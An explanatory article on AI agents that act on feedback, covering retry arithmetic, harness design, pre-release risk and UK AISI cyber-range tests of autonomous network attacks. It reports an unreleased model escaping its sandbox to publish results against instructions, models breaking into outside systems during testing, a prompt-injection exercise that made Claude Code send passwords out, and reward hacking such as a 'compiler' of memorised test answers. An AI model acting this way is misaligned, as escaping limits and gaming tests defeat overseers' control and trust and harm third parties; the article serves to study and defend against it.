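# AI systems that reason and act in high-stakes domains, and how to contain them before release

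## What is a closed-loop AI capability, and what does "before release" cover?

A closed-loop AI capability is an AI system's ability to plan a step, carry it out on a real computer or instrument, and use the result to choose the next step, without needing a person in between. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first reached the public as programs that replied to typed text with more text. Developers have since connected these models to command lines, web browsers, company databases and laboratory equipment, where their output changes things outside the conversation. Cybersecurity and laboratory science are the two fields where such changes could do the most damage. Some of the risk arises before release, while developers train, test and use the models inside the company.

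### Open and closed loops

The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control engineering. A boiler on a timer is an open loop. It burns for an hour each morning however warm the house is, because the timer gets no information about the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature, comparing it with the chosen setting, and switching the heating on or off. Its next reading reflects what the heating did, so it can compensate if someone leaves a window open.

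Suppose a company's web server has stopped responding. A chatbot can give a likely cause and a list of commands to type, but if it guesses wrong about which software the server runs, it gets no feedback to correct its answer. An agent connects to the server, runs the first command, reads the error message, works out that the configuration file is in a different folder, looks there and tries again until the site loads. Both may have the same knowledge, but the agent can recover from a bad first guess, which is much of the reason feedback raises capability.

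An administrator who types in the chatbot's commands and pastes the errors back also creates a loop, but the administrator can stop it at any turn. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online essay that applies the engineering terms to AI, proposes legal limits on closed-loop AI on the grounds that an open-loop system needs someone else to improve its results, which gives a human the chance to exercise judgment. The essay acknowledges that the line between the two is hard to draw. No physical system is perfectly open, two open-loop systems can combine into a closed one, and a model whose parameters never change can still alter its behaviour through the text it keeps in memory.

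One reader of the essay replied that feeding a system's output back in as input is not enough for a closed loop; the system must also receive some measure of how well the output served the goal. By that standard, an agent that reads "connection refused" is in a closed loop, but a chatbot rereading its own last paragraph is not. Another reader noted that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, under fixed limits on how far and how fast the controller may change a setting. This second point seems right, and it counts against treating feedback as dangerous in itself. The danger depends at least as much on what the loop can reach and the limits it runs under.

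### The parts of an agent

An agent is a model connected to tools and memory so that it can pursue a task over many steps. The programmer Simon Willison defines it more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with expenses from a business trip. Claude, the company's model, reads photographs of receipts, extracts the amounts and files them in the expense system. The system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude does not have that figure, so it requests permission to look up the expense policy, then continues using what it finds.

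The model writes the plan and each next command as text, which has to be executed by tools such as a terminal, a browser or an expense system. Memory holds what has happened so far, such as that the first folder was empty. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions, permissions and limits. It passes each command to the right tool, returns the result to the model and ends the run when some condition is met, so the loop is largely a product of the harness. Permissions can be fine-grained. For example, users of Anthropic's apps can set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked, so Claude might be allowed to read a calendar but have to ask before sending an invitation.

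Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, write the whole arrangement as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The notation is a reminder that a test result belongs to S. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a programming agent whose designers wrote commands and feedback to suit a language model: the interface made a material difference to performance even with the model held fixed. United Nations University likewise advises evaluators to assess the full system, since a modest model in a well-designed harness can be more dependable than a strong model in a poor one. A developer who measures a model in one harness therefore learns only part of what it can do in another.

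The same model can be open-loop in one product and closed-loop in another. With no tools switched on, Claude replies about the broken server and does nothing more. On claude.ai, Claude can also run code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where files last for a single session. This closes the loop, but Claude can affect very little. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, works on the user's own machine, with access to its files, command line and network, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains.

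The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. An agent that may search every file as it sees fit but change none has considerable autonomy and a small action-space. One that may rewrite files, but only with approval at each step, has a larger action-space and little autonomy. A loop that requires human approval can still run almost as if it were closed, because people may approve requests with little scrutiny. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests, and that people paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw.

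### What makes a domain high-stakes

A domain is high-stakes when the effects of an action fall on third parties, cannot be undone, or spread faster than people can respond. Home heating is usually low-stakes, since a faulty thermostat makes one household cold for an evening.

Zhu and Cai distinguish the people an agent affects from the user who delegates to it, because those people may bear the consequences without having agreed to anything, and they need their own ways to find out, object and obtain a remedy. For example, an agent that breaks into someone else's server harms people who may never have heard of it, whereas one that botches a repair harms the server's owner, who chose to use it.

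To illustrate reversibility, IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, whose mistakes are easy to correct, with one that emails outsiders. Dayos, a Singapore automation company featured in the framework, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos uses the same model throughout but varies its authority with the stakes, which is sensible when an organisation can sort its tasks in advance.

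Human oversight, the usual safeguard, is less effective when agents act quickly. IMDA warns that an agent can do harm through an unauthorized action before anyone catches it, and that people who must continuously approve actions stop paying attention.

Cyberattacks have all of these properties because the victims are outsiders, nobody can take back stolen data, and software acts in seconds. Laboratory biology leaves more time to intervene because cells take time to grow, but an escaped pathogen may be impossible to recall. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, quantifies severity. The risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

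The framework's top risk tiers include closed-loop abilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top tier if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and execute a new kind of attack from a general goal. In biology, a model reaches the top tier if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention, or if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Advice could be enough to meet the second biology criterion, so an open-loop system can also be dangerous when a capable person carries out the steps it cannot.

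In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties stronger safeguards to set levels of ability. OpenAI's description includes the condition that Astra has "the right tools and access", so the judgment is partly about the model's harness.

### The stages before release

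General release is when a model becomes available to the public. Four stages come before it: training, when the developer adjusts the model's parameters; testing; internal use by the company's staff; and limited access for selected outsiders. Developers divide the sequence slightly differently, and the stages overlap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, refers to research, internal deployment and external deployment, and pairs research with sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to contain a model's actions.

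Developers now train agents partly by having them attempt tasks, run code and earn a reward for success, so a model acts on real computers while it is still learning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models reached the internet without permission during training in May 2026 and broke into another company's systems during testing in July.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from internal use. An unreleased model, built to work alone for long periods, was attempting a public benchmark in efficient model training. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but under the benchmark's rules, entrants were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spent about an hour finding a way past the sandbox and published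 its result. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries later cited it. The episode hurt no one and arguably helped the benchmark, but an unreleased model had made a public change that OpenAI could not undo. OpenAI paused internal access after this and similar episodes, and restored limited access only after adding new tests and monitoring.

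With limited outside access, people outside the company that developed the model start using it, often on systems the company does not run. A company may also withhold a model from general release because of the damage it could do, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that testing should not focus mainly on the period just before release. Such testing suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. METR worries that a powerful AI model endangers the public as soon as it exists: thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals nobody gave it. Training is also harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop using it internally, but the weights, the numbers that make up the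 model, can still be stolen. METR accepts that tests before release are necessary but wants earlier ones as well, at the latest before widespread internal use. The OpenAI episodes support the concern about unintended behaviour. METR gives no cases of theft or insider misuse, only arguments that they could happen.

Written policy still only partly covers the period before release. OpenAI defines severe harm to include harm from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". Yet the assessment process in the same framework applies to models deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI says that its separate Preparedness Framework may go further than the law requires.

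### Misuse and unauthorized action

A person can misuse a model by directing it to do something harmful, and the model may work exactly as instructed. A model can also cause harm through unauthorized action, which IMDA defines as action beyond the agent's permitted scope, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires. This can happen without a malicious user or any ill intent in the model. The GitHub posting resulted from an ordinary research task and two conflicting sets of instructions.

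The usual defences against misuse are training the model to refuse, running classifiers (automated detectors that flag or block certain content), and vetting customers. These focus on the request or the person making it, so none of them would have stopped the GitHub posting, where the request was innocent and the customer was OpenAI. Stopping it would have required a sandbox the model couldn't escape or a monitor that detected its attempt to get out. Conversely, keeping an agent within its instructions does not protect against a user who gives it harmful ones.

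Some cases fall in between, such as attacks by outsiders, which Anthropic lists as a separate risk. These include hiding instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking task that sent the employee's passwords to an outside address. Claude completed it in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee meant no harm and Claude did as the employee asked, so a classifier would not have flagged either of them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the attack. This kind of containment works regardless of what causes the harmful action, which is a strong reason to build it first.

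The balance between the two sources changes from stage to stage. Until outsiders get access, only staff and thieves can misuse a model, and testers often deliberately relax the safeguards against misuse to measure the model's full capabilities. Most of the protection at that point has to come from confining or monitoring the model.

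## Why does acting on feedback change what a model can do?

An agent that sees the result of each action can finish tasks that the same model would nearly always fail in a single pass, because it can try again after a mistake instead of failing the whole task. How much this helps depends mainly on how reliably the agent detects errors.

### What the loop adds

Most simply, acting on feedback lets a model correct its errors. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to control simulated robots. Some programs carried out a fixed sequence of movements. Others checked the camera image and the gripper as they went, so they could try again if the robot missed an object. When the same model wrote both kinds of program, the ones that checked succeeded far more often.

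Comparisons like this, which change only the feedback, are better evidence than a high score alone. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) examines a popular benchmark of simulated household chores, such as finding a bowl, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet. If a scripted routine using a table of frequencies can pass such a test, passing it does not show that an agent observes anything.

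Feedback also makes repeated guessing worthwhile when something can check the guesses, as software tests do for programs and proof checkers do for mathematics. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, up to 250 independent attempts at each of a set of real software bugs. Judged by each project's own tests, one attempt fixed 15.9% of the bugs. With 250 attempts, at least one succeeded for 56% of them. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt.

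Extra computing time can therefore substitute for a better model. In the same experiments, five attempts per bug with the cheap model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o, a stronger model, solved 24% for $39. The models and prices are out of date, but anyone with a cheap model and a good test can still do the same.

An agent can get some information only by acting. While repairing a server, for example, it may learn from an error message that a backup copy exists, which gives it an option it could not have listed at the start. Partial results also narrow the search, but only if the agent can use them to choose its next attempt. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, but if each wheel clicked at the right digit, 40 tries would always be enough to open it.

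### The arithmetic of a 32-step task

Suppose a task has n = 32 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p = 0.9. If it works through them once, with no second tries, every step has to go right:

P = pⁿ = 0.9³² ≈ 3.4%

Now give the agent up to m = 3 tries at each step, and suppose it always notices a failure. It then fails a step only when all three tries fail:

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)ⁿ = (1 − 0.1³)³² = 0.999³² ≈ 97%

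This takes little extra work because most steps succeed the first time, so the agent needs only about 36 tries in all. An agent that could check only the finished job would have to repeat the whole task after each failure. To reach the same 97%, it would need to be allowed up to 99 full runs, and it would use about 28 on average, or roughly 900 steps. Feedback helps most when it arrives early, before the agent has built more work on a mistake.

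The result is much worse if the agent misses some of its failures. Let d be the chance that it notices one. An unnoticed failure spoils the task, because the agent moves on as if the step had worked. The chance of getting a step right within three tries is then

q = p(1 + x + x²), where x = (1 − p)d

The three terms in the bracket stand for success on the first try, on the second after one noticed failure, and on the third after two. With d = 0.5, x is 0.05 and q is about 0.947, so the chance of finishing all 32 steps is q³² ≈ 18%. With unlimited tries, q rises only slightly, to p/(1 − x).

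| Share of failures noticed | Success with up to three tries per step | Success with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Half | 18% | 18% |
| 90% | 69% | 70% |
| 99% | 94% | 97% |
| All | 97% | 100% |

Until the agent catches nearly all of its failures, a better check is worth far more than extra tries.

Steps that the agent cannot do also limit its success rate, however many times it tries. If each of the 32 steps has a 2% chance of being impossible for this agent, the chance that all of them are possible is 0.98³² ≈ 52%, so its success rate cannot exceed that. To do better, the agent would need a different route, a new tool or a better model. Brown and colleagues saw an extreme case in Pythia, a family of older models with little training in programming, which solved none of a set of contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

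### Why retries fail together

These formulas assume that each try at a step has the same chance of success whatever happened on earlier tries, and that the chance of success at one step doesn't depend on whether the previous step succeeded. Real agents break both assumptions, usually in ways that make retries less useful.

A 90% success rate per step can mean that every step has a 90% chance of working, or that nine steps in ten always work and the tenth never does. In both cases, a single pass through 32 randomly drawn steps succeeds 3.4% of the time. If the system detects every failure and can try each step up to three times, the figure rises to 97% in the first case but stays at 3.4% in the second, because retrying doesn't help with a step that never works.

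Most sets of tasks lie somewhere between. For a single problem i, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts works is

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

so the chance of complete failure shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the average over many problems can improve much more slowly, because a small number with tiny values of pᵢ hold it back.

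Tests of agents show this clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the groups of an agent's repeated runs at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Failed attempts may also make later ones worse. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, examines results from a programming agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on its first attempt. If its attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three, but it solved only 81.2%. Yang blames the failed attempts, which stay in the text the model reads before trying again. His mathematical model fits the data almost perfectly, but he calculated its one free value from the single result it had to explain. Two other agents that started afresh each time also fell far short of what independent attempts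 would achieve. One solved 33.2% with one attempt and 49.5% with five, compared with a predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes those shortfalls to some problems being harder than others, which could explain much of the first agent's shortfall too.

There is more direct evidence of contamination in very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems. When choosing among four actions, the models had a 6% chance of picking the one that was about to fail. After they had tried it and read the error message, they had a 54% chance of picking it again. They tended to copy the failed command because its text was in their context. Telling them not to repeat it did not help, but 76% of the effect disappeared when the harness replaced the command with a short description of the failure. So the value of feedback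 depends partly on how the harness presents it.

Larger and newer models recover better from mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model, and found that the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating it. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

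It is also doubtful that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, much like the constant p above. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR found they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord later concluded that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on, but Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, would produce the same pattern. In Zhao's experiments, two open-weight models did worse on the same opening steps when asked for twice as many steps in total.

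The 97% in the worked example is therefore close to a best case. Retries will usually help less than the formula predicts, although they still more than tripled a success rate in the software bug data.

### Where loops are strong and where they are weak

A feedback loop helps an agent most when the feedback is fast, cheap and clear. Speed and cost limit how many tries the agent can make. If each try at a step has a 1 in 100 chance of working, the agent needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At ten seconds a try, that takes about 50 minutes. If each try means growing cells for a week, it takes nearly six years, unless the laboratory can run many tries at once.

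Calling the model during a task can slow a system down. In the robot study, designs that did this took between 43 and 327 seconds on one benchmark, while programs that did their own checking took 31 to 35 seconds. Lai and colleagues conclude that routine checks belong in ordinary code, with the model called only when something fails. They also found that when a model revised its programs after practice runs, most of the improvement came in the first four rounds, with little after the eighth.

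The clarity of the feedback determines d, the share of failures the agent notices. A crash clearly signals that a program has failed, but many tasks have no such signal, which makes it hard to pick the right answer from many attempts. Brown and colleagues had a small model answer mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. With the best automatic methods of choosing one answer, such as taking the most common, the share answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

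Asking a model to reread its own work is a poor substitute for outside feedback. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 school mathematics problems, and it got 95.5% right. After two rounds of reviewing its answers, it got 89.0% right, because it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When the researchers stopped the process as soon as an answer was correct, the score rose to 97.5%. Part of that gain is automatic, because the model could no longer change a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and developers now train models to check their reasoning before they answer, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. But rereading still adds no new evidence about the world, whereas running a program does. Zhu and Cai similarly recommend verifying an agent's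 work by comparing the actual state of the system with the goal, not just asking the model whether it succeeded.

Using another model as the judge is only a limited help, because the judge also makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated checking, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Wrong acceptances are more serious because they end the search for a better answer, while a wrong rejection usually just leads to an extra try. With a judge that missed a third of the failures, the agent would have about a 31% chance of completing the 32-step task.

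Repeating the check may not catch more wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested judges drawn at random from eight language models, and they accepted 50.7% of wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised that to 53.4%. A majority vote makes the likelier verdict even more likely, so a wrong answer that fools most judges is accepted more often.

Feedback loops also help less where a failure can raise an alarm. Suppose the agent notices every failure, but half of its failed tries alert a defender who shuts it out. The chance of completing 32 steps is again 18%, because the formula depends only on how often a failure leads to another try. A network defender can therefore make a long attack much less likely to succeed without catching most of the attacker's actions, as long as failed ones stand out. An agent attacking an undefended test network doesn't face this risk.

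### Improving the score instead of the work

An agent in a loop improves whatever the feedback measures, which may not be what its user wants. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving the goal behind it. This can happen while a developer trains a model. When it happens within a single session, with no change to the model's parameters, researchers call it in-context reward hacking.

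In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited college application essays over five rounds while a second copy of the model scored each draft and suggested changes. The scoring copy came to give the essays much higher scores than human readers did, and the human scores fell in the last round. Another copy, which had not seen the earlier drafts, gave scores close to the human ones. This suggests that the inflation came from the history the writer and judge shared, rather than from using a model as judge. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

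A judge of essays might drift because quality is a matter of taste. Software tests are less subjective, but agents can still follow them too closely. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) gave models programming problems in which the answers to two tests were swapped, so no correct program could pass them. The models saw one failing test at a time and could revise their programs. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost accuracy over successive rounds. Claude had kept improving when the tests were correct.

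For most of the models, the most common failure was reinterpreting the problem so that the incorrect tests seemed to make sense. Only a minority of the errors were crude tricks such as writing the expected answers into the code. This makes the behaviour look more like misplaced trust in the feedback than cheating, but the user gets a broken program either way.

Training can make such errors more common. Chen and colleagues counted 229 in one of the smaller models before it learned from practice with feedback, and 855 afterward. Adding examples with misleading tests to the training cut the number to 85, but the model then did slightly worse on an ordinary programming benchmark, apparently because it had also become too resistant to correct feedback. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had warned that models trained against imperfect checks might learn to exploit their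 weaknesses.

Agents can also pass every test they are shown and still not do the job. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that used each feature separately, but hidden tests used the features together, as the written instructions required. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. One produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

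The gap between visible and hidden test results was larger for bigger programs and weaker models, and further rounds of work did not reliably close it. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because a program whose parts do not work together may just be unfinished. But someone relying on the visible tests would find it hard to tell an unfinished program from reward hacking.

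More tries can even make results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies systems that generate many answers and keep the one an imperfect judge scores highest. As the number of answers grows, the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls, because the system becomes more likely to pick an answer that the judge overrates. The arithmetic above leaves out this effect because it treats missed failures as random, but an agent that searches hard enough will tend to find the failures its check misses.

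The same mechanism can lead an agent to bypass the limits placed on it. A blocked network connection returns an error message, much as a mistyped command does, and an agent built to work around errors may try to work around both. The OpenAI model that posted its results on GitHub first had to get past its sandbox. Developers cannot simply train persistence away, because it is largely what makes a loop useful. They need the agent to recognize which obstacles are limits it should respect, and they need containment for when it gets this wrong.

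### What goes when the person goes

Someone who carries out a model's suggestions by hand also acts as a safeguard, often without meaning to. They may refuse, ask a colleague or notice something odd. When an agent carries out the steps itself, that safeguard is gone unless the developer builds a replacement.

The individual steps of a harmful task can look harmless. Office workers list the files in a folder, compress them and send them to an outside address every day, but a thief could take the same three steps. A classifier that examines each request separately may not block any of them. To detect the theft, it would need the whole sequence and information about whether the sender had permission.

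Long tasks give a person many chances to object. If someone has a 5% chance of objecting at each step, the chance of at least one objection in 32 steps is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. This again assumes independence, so it is probably too high. A person who has not seen the purpose by step 10 may not see it by step 30, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Still, even a modest chance of refusal adds up over a long task. Models trained to refuse harmful requests can provide some of the same protection, but if a request is worded so that a model doesn't refuse at the first step, it probably won't refuse at later ones. Several people who each handle part of a job are less likely to all miss the same problem.

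### Is it only a difference of degree?

A person who runs a chatbot's commands and reports the error messages back to it has already closed the loop, and *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* concedes that the combination of person and chatbot can also become dangerous. Its author also agreed with a reader that some systems are more closed than others because they take in more feedback and use it more. On this view, giving a model tools only speeds up what people could already do.

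The difference is one of degree, but it can be very large. The worked example takes about 36 tries. If a person needs two minutes to enter each command and copy back the result, the task takes over an hour. An agent that needs five seconds per try finishes in about three minutes. The person can run only one such loop at a time, whereas an organisation with enough computing power can run thousands.

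Some tasks that were possible in principle with a chatbot and a patient user become practical only when the user no longer has to take part, because repeated attempts then cost so little. In the 2024 experiment on software bugs, each attempt with the cheap model cost less than a cent, so 250 attempts at one bug cost about $1.80. It would hardly be worth paying a programmer to copy and paste through that many attempts, and few would do it unpaid.

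The most important difference between a chatbot and an agent may be how many people can complete a task with each. A chatbot's user has to recognise when a step has failed and know which part of the result to report. Given the same advice from the same chatbot, a novice who misses half the failures in the 32-step task has an 18% chance of finishing, while an expert who misses one in 100 has a 94% chance. An agent that detects failures as well as the expert would give the novice the same 94% chance. For harmful tasks, this could greatly increase the number of people able to carry them out, by adding those whom lack of skill had held back.

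The objection is stronger for users who are already experts, since they can supply good feedback themselves and gain mainly in speed and scale. It is also stronger in fields where results arrive slowly. If an experiment takes a week, it makes little difference whether a person or a program spends ten minutes reading the result. Letting a model act on feedback should therefore change more in cybersecurity, where a computer can return a result within seconds, than in work with living cells. There, the quality of a model's advice may matter almost as much as its ability to act, so limiting its tools would remove less of the danger.

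## How far can AI carry out a cyberattack without a person guiding it?

The best models of late 2026 can take over a well-secured simulated company network with no human help if they start with some access and nobody is actively defending it. Most of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. Until April 2026, no model had completed even AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

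### Single skills and whole attacks

In 2023, AI systems' cybersecurity skills were usually tested with graded questions and answers, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods. AISI often had only a short time with a model before its release, so it wanted tests it could automate and moved almost directly to capture-the-flag challenges. In these challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a prepared system to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. The model can act and see the results, but each challenge covers one skill in a self-contained setting.

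Models can now solve most such challenges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers six longer single-skill tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted a cap on computing. But it completed a whole simulated attack in only 3 of 10 attempts.

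Part of the gap arises because a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines, and the chance of failure grows with each step. The attacker also has to decide which machine is worth attention, remember details from hours earlier and give up on routes that lead nowhere. In a single challenge, the person who set it has already made most of those choices.

Single-skill scores can also miss large differences between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security company Irregular ran on the model with OpenAI's cooperation. On short tasks that simulate parts of a network attack, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 94%. On longer scenarios that required planning and recovery from failures, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

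A cyber range is a simulated computer network built to test whether an attacker can carry out a whole attack. AISI has experts build its ranges from machines, services and weaknesses arranged in a chain, and the attacker starts with initial access. Testers give an AI model a goal and a computing budget, then let it work without guidance. They record how many steps it completes as well as whether it finishes, so they can distinguish a model that stalls at step 5 from one that stalls at step 30.

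### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from initial survey to complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

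The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across all ten, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 3 runs in 10 would imply a success rate of about 96.3% per step, including any retries (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), and the failed runs would have averaged about 12 steps. The hardest steps therefore seem to come fairly late in the chain, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

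AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model and reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Under the same simple assumption, that requires a 98.4% success rate per step, so cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% is enough to double the number of completed attacks.

The improvement from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. GPT-5.5's count also rose slightly, from 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 of 10 in AISI's later results.

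Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", also suggest that the newer checkpoint was better. The range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Test results for one version of a model may therefore understate what a later version can do, even if the developer never announces a new model.

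Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run real network because they had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it network access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

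Other models soon caught up. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which put open models roughly seven months behind the leading closed ones on this test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, concludes that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer limited to a few closed models. Developers cannot withdraw this ability from a model after publishing its weights.

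### How the computing budget changes the result

Models get further into an attack when they can work for longer. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models were still completing further steps as they approached that limit, and AISI expects they would get further with a higher one. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, perhaps because they are better at using a failure to choose what to try next. A model that fails to finish within 100 million tokens might therefore still finish with more.

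For single-skill tasks, AISI sets a much lower cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years. It measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task leading models could complete 80% of the time under this cap had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat this trend by a wide margin. The exact margin is unclear because both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a limit on task length.

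The cost of an attempt depends on the model. According to The Decoder, AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The cheaper model may be much less capable, and repeated attempts help little if they all fail at the same step. But if a model sometimes succeeds, the price of another attempt would hardly deter an attacker.

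### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months designing, building and securing "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The simulated network follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls.

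The builders of Zero Energy also didn't deliberately include a way to take over the network. In The Last Ones, they had planted weaknesses, so a model that kept looking was sure to have something to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, says Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can discover an attack path for itself.

| Model | Attacks completed | Median time | Median cost |
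|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra made a twelfth attempt, but an unrelated technical fault ended it early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines used those figures, although the typical run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares passing a test with building one, and that the comparison doesn't indicate how long human attackers would need.

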